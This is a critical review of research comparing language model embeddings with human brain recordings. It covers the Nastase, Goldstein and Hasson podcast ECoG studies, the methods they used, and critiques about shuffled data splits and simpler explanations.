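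He now presents language models partly as measuring instruments. Shared Minds Lab says they make it possible to quantify what a word means in its context. Much as the 2020 essay did, the lab also describes them as systems that pick up the patterns of language through simple statistical learning. Its tone on experimental control is milder than before. It calls its naturalistic approach "complementary" to controlled experiments, whereas the title of *Keep it real* disputed their "primacy".

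In June 2025, Nastase defended this line of research in a signed review on his *Open reviews* page. Some researchers had suggested that studies comparing language models with brains shuffled their data before dividing it into training and test sets. Shuffling puts neighboring moments of a story in both sets, so a model can score well just by filling in the gaps. Nastase checked a number of papers, including several by Caucheteux and King, and reported that they kept the test data in unbroken stretches. He wrote that the same was true of all his work with Hasson, and conceded that his selection of papers was biased.

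Nastase seems to have taken no public position on AI risk, safety or governance. None of the papers or talks listed on his CV from 2020 to February 2025 is about those subjects.

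## What has his work with Goldstein and Hasson found about language models and the brain?

Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson have found that a language model's embeddings predict activity in the brain's language areas, and that larger models predict it better, up to a point. They also argue that brains and language models share some computational principles. Other groups have repeatedly reproduced the finding that embeddings predict brain activity, but still dispute what it means.

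Most of the evidence comes from epilepsy patients at New York University who listened to a half-hour podcast while ECoG electrodes recorded their brain activity. The podcast was "Monkey in the Middle", a story of about 5,000 words from *This American Life*. Four of the studies below use that podcast and largely the same patients, so they aren't independent tests.

### How the encoding model works

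Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version of the group's procedure in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*:

1. Run the transcript through a language model and save every word's embedding at each layer. (Layers are the model's successive stages of processing.)
2. At each electrode, measure the strength of fast electrical activity, between 70 and 200 cycles per second, which tends to rise when nearby neurons fire.
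3. Pick a time lag, such as 300 milliseconds after each word begins, and average the activity over a 200-millisecond window around it.
4. Fit the regression on nine tenths of the podcast and correlate its predictions with the recording on the remaining tenth. Repeat until each tenth has served as the test.

The researchers did this for 161 lags, from two seconds before a word begins to two seconds after. They kept the 160 of 1,339 electrodes whose activity GloVe's fixed lists could predict, so that the choice wouldn't favor any of the language models.

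The largest model describes each word with 8,192 numbers, but there are only about 4,500 words to fit them on, so ordinary regression would overfit. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalizing large weights. It minimizes

Σ(*y* − *w · x*)² + λΣ*w*²

where the first sum runs over the words, the second over the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an embedding has only one number, which is 1 for one word and −1 for another, and the electrode's activity is 2 and −2. Ordinary regression gives a weight of 2. With λ = 2, ridge regression gives 4/(2 + 2), or 1. The researchers choose λ by trying several values within the training data.

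### The 2022 study

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) claimed that the brain predicts the next word before hearing it, registers surprise when the word arrives, and represents each word in context. GPT-2 does something similar in each case. Nastase was the seventh of 32 authors. The study used nine patients, and its method was simpler than the later one because it reduced each embedding to 50 numbers and used ordinary regression.

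The researchers first tested whether people can predict the words in a story. They had 50 volunteers guess each word of the transcript from the words before it. The volunteers were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The words they predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well, with a correlation of 0.79.

The patients had no such task and simply listened. GloVe's list for a word still predicted their brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, which suggests that they were expecting it. But because words follow each other in regular ways, the next word's list also contains information about the words just heard, which may still be affecting the brain.

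Goldstein and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. They replaced GloVe's lists with random numbers, so that related words no longer had similar lists, and removed pairs of words that occurred more than once. They also found that adding the next word to the previous one improved the prediction of brain activity. Then they looked at words that weren't among GPT-2's top five predictions. Before such a word began, brain activity matched the word GPT-2 had predicted, and afterward it matched the word people heard.

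This is good evidence, but it doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so a brain area that only retained those words would also partly match the guess. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that correlations before a word begins may come from prediction or from leftover traces of earlier context, and that the two are hard to separate.

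The evidence for surprise is more straightforward. A word's surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability GPT-2 gives it. A probability of 0.82 means a surprise of about 0.2, and a probability of 0.01 means about 4.6. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, brain activity was higher for more surprising words, as earlier studies had found. Before the word began, activity was higher when GPT-2's prediction was more confident.

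To test the third claim, the researchers compared GloVe with GPT-2's contextual embeddings. GPT-2's embeddings predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where GloVe had failed. GPT-2's advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged each word's embeddings into one. Swapping the embeddings of "monkey" between two places in the story also made the predictions worse.

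Goldstein and colleagues call GPT-2's architecture biologically infeasible because it handles many words in parallel, and they don't claim that the brain carries out these steps the same way. They also wrote that language models cannot generate new meaningful ideas, a claim that is hard to defend now that such models prove new theorems.

### Shared responses across brains

Zada, Goldstein and colleagues studied live conversation instead of a podcast, recording five pairs of epilepsy patients as they talked face to face. Their paper, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Neuron* in 2024. Nastase is the last of 17 authors on the published version.

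Zada and colleagues used a language model's embeddings to find out what a speaker's brain activity has in common with a listener's, which intersubject correlation can't show. They fitted an encoding model to predict the speaker's activity from the embeddings, then used the same weights to predict the listener's activity for the same words. The predictions worked, so the two brains must share some of the information in the embeddings.

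Speakers also hear their own voices, so a match between speaker and listener could come partly from both people hearing the same sounds. The timing suggests that shared sound isn't the whole explanation, because the content appeared in the speaker's brain before she said the word and could hear it, and in the listener's brain afterward. It is hard to tell how widely this holds, because there were only ten patients and their electrodes were in different places.

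The podcast studies usually fit a separate model to each electrode, which makes poor use of noisy recordings. Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues combined the recordings of eight patients in *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment* (*Nature Computational Science*, 2025). Nastase was the last of 13 authors and is listed as an equal contributor with Goldstein.

Hyperalignment requires the same number of locations in both brains, but one patient may have 40 useful electrodes and another only 10. The study therefore used a related method, the shared response model. Let *Xᵢ* be patient *i*'s recordings, with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment. The method looks for a small set of time courses *S* that all patients share, and a matrix *Wᵢ* for each patient, that together minimize

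Σ‖*Xᵢ* − *WᵢS*‖²

The columns of each *Wᵢ* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying a patient's recordings by the transpose of *Wᵢ* therefore maps them into the shared space, and multiplying the result by *Wᵢ* maps it back to that patient's electrodes.

Encoding models did substantially better in the shared space. According to a third-party summary of the study, the average gain was 37%, with the biggest improvements in language areas such as the superior temporal gyrus. The researchers also mapped the shared signal back to individual electrodes to remove noise.

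Some gain was to be expected, because the patients all heard the same podcast and keeping only their shared activity removes much of what no language model could have predicted. The higher score is useful to anyone who wants cleaner data, but it isn't evidence that language models work more like brains than the earlier scores suggested. The shared space also leaves out activity specific to individual listeners.

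### Model size

Hong and colleagues, with Nastase as the fifteenth of 16 authors, compared language models with between 82 million and 70 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Prediction of brain activity improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size, until it leveled off at around 7 billion parameters.

Larger models are usually also trained on more text, which could explain the trend. The researchers therefore separately compared four models from the GPT-Neo family, which were all trained on the same text and range from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. The three larger models predicted activity significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes.

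Larger models also use more numbers to represent each word, which gives the regression more predictors. When the researchers reduced every embedding to 50 numbers, the trend remained but all the scores fell. They report doing this separately for the training and test data. If they did, the two sets would have different axes, which could explain part of the fall.

As models got larger, they kept getting better at predicting the podcast's words after their predictions of brain activity had plateaued. Hong and colleagues suggest that the largest models learn rare features of language that hardly occur in the podcast's 5,000 words. If so, the plateau may reflect the podcast's length more than anything about the brain. They found support for this when scores rose as they fitted the regressions on more of the recording.

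These models are all old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest, Llama 2, dates from 2023. The companies that make today's strongest models generally don't release the models' internal embeddings, so outside researchers can't test them this way.

### Model depth

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues asked whether the order of a model's layers matches the order of events in the brain. Nastase was the fourth of 22 authors. For each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the team found the lag at which its embeddings best predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region that includes Broca's area. This lag was later for deeper layers, with a correlation of 0.85 between depth and lag for words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly.

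They found similar correlations in the anterior superior temporal gyrus (0.92) and the temporal pole (0.93). In the temporal pole, the peaks ran from about 100 milliseconds before a word to about 400 milliseconds after it. They found no clear order in the middle superior temporal gyrus, which is close to the early auditory cortex.

The figure of 0.85 measures how orderly the peaks are, not how accurately the model predicts brain activity. Neighboring layers have similar embeddings, so the 48 layers aren't 48 independent observations, and the paper's very small p-values make the result look more certain than it is.

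The order could also have a simpler explanation. The researchers took each embedding when the model had read only the preceding words, so early layers might represent the previous word, late layers the coming one, and the layers in between a mixture of the two. To test this, they built 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers produced a stronger order than the blends did. The order also appeared with Llama 2, but not with hand-built descriptions of each word's sounds, parts, grammar and meaning.

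The result is best supported in the inferior frontal gyrus, where the researchers had 46 electrodes. For words GPT-2 XL had failed to predict, the correlation there was still 0.81, compared with 0.57 in the temporal pole, where they had only six electrodes, and 0.09 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus.

*Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), with Nastase as last author, examined attention heads, the parts within a model's layers that carry information from one word to another. In fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, different heads best predicted activity in different brain regions.

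In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found little sign of a match between the model's layers and brain regions. They used fMRI scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and embeddings from a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT, an older language model. Most pairs of layers predicted activity in most of the 416 brain regions about equally well. If the model's depth matched the brain's hierarchy, early layers should have done best in sensory areas and later layers in areas that handle meaning. The best layer for a given region also varied between languages.

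This challenges the idea that different layers match different places in the brain. It has much less bearing on the timing result, because the scanner took one image every two seconds and the longest sequence Goldstein, Ham and colleagues found lasted about half a second. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI is slow and that ECoG studies have reported hierarchical effects. They also gave BERT only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average, while GPT-2 XL had up to 1,023 preceding words.

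However, some of the Princeton group's results agree with Yang's. Hong and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-Neo model, earlier layers best predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus, and later layers did so in the inferior frontal gyrus. In the largest, layers in the first quarter of the model best predicted activity at most electrodes, and the regional order appeared only when the researchers restricted the analysis to the first half of the model. The match between layer depth and timing is better supported than the match between layer depth and brain region, though the evidence for it comes from nine patients and one story.

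### Shuffled data and simpler explanations

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) question the scores themselves in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, which seems to be the published version of their 2025 preprint "Illusions of Alignment". They reanalyzed an influential 2021 study in which Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings and reported that the models best at predicting words were also best at predicting brain activity.

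That study had shuffled its data before dividing them into training and test sets. Hadidi and colleagues built a comparison model that contained only information about which moments were close together in time, and none about language. On shuffled data, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they tested on unbroken stretches of data, it scored zero, as its design guaranteed, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The link between how well models predicted words and how well they predicted brain activity also disappeared, unless they included the older models that ignore context.

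Nastase wrote in his June 2025 review that all his work with Hasson used unbroken stretches for testing. The model-size study did, and Hadidi and colleagues cite an earlier version of the layer study as doing so too. But according to the methods section of the 2022 paper, the researchers "randomly split" the words into training and test sets. Either that wording is imprecise or Nastase overlooked one of his best-known papers with Hasson.

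If the split was random, the claim about context is the most open to doubt. The podcast has a new word about every third of a second, so most test words would have had close neighbors in the training set. The contextual embeddings of neighboring words share most of their context, and a regression could use this to estimate roughly where in the story a word falls. GloVe embeddings would help much less with that. Swapping the embeddings of two uses of "monkey" doesn't settle the matter, because it also removes the information about position. Hong and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested on unbroken stretches of the same podcast, and contextual embeddings still did much better than GloVe. A random split wouldn't affect the finding about surprise, which compares levels of activity and needs no training set.

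Hadidi and colleagues also found that, even on unbroken stretches, much simpler information accounted for more than 80% of the variation in brain activity that GPT-2 XL explained. This information was a word's or sentence's position in the text, the number of words and, for one dataset, GloVe word embeddings. Position and word count alone accounted for nearly all the variation that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained.

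This problem could affect any of the podcast studies. Hong and colleagues compared trained models with an untrained one, with GloVe, and with features of sound and grammar, and the trained models did better than all of them. But they didn't put all the simple features into one regression to see how much the language model added, and those features didn't include a word's position in the story. The results on size and depth are harder to attribute to position, because it is the same whichever model or layer a researcher uses.

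Hadidi and colleagues write that many studies avoid these mistakes and that their own conclusions apply only to the three datasets they reanalyzed. Those datasets were small (the ECoG one had only 416 words), which puts large models at a disadvantage. They also cite an earlier version of the model-size study among those that did find a link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity.

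Yang and colleagues, who also tested on unbroken stretches, found that fixed word lists did as well as BERT or better in all three languages. BERT's last layer still added information beyond its input layer, which ignores context, in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input layer added none beyond the last layer. The researchers suggest that much of what predicts brain activity is basic information about word meaning, which models of very different design all contain.
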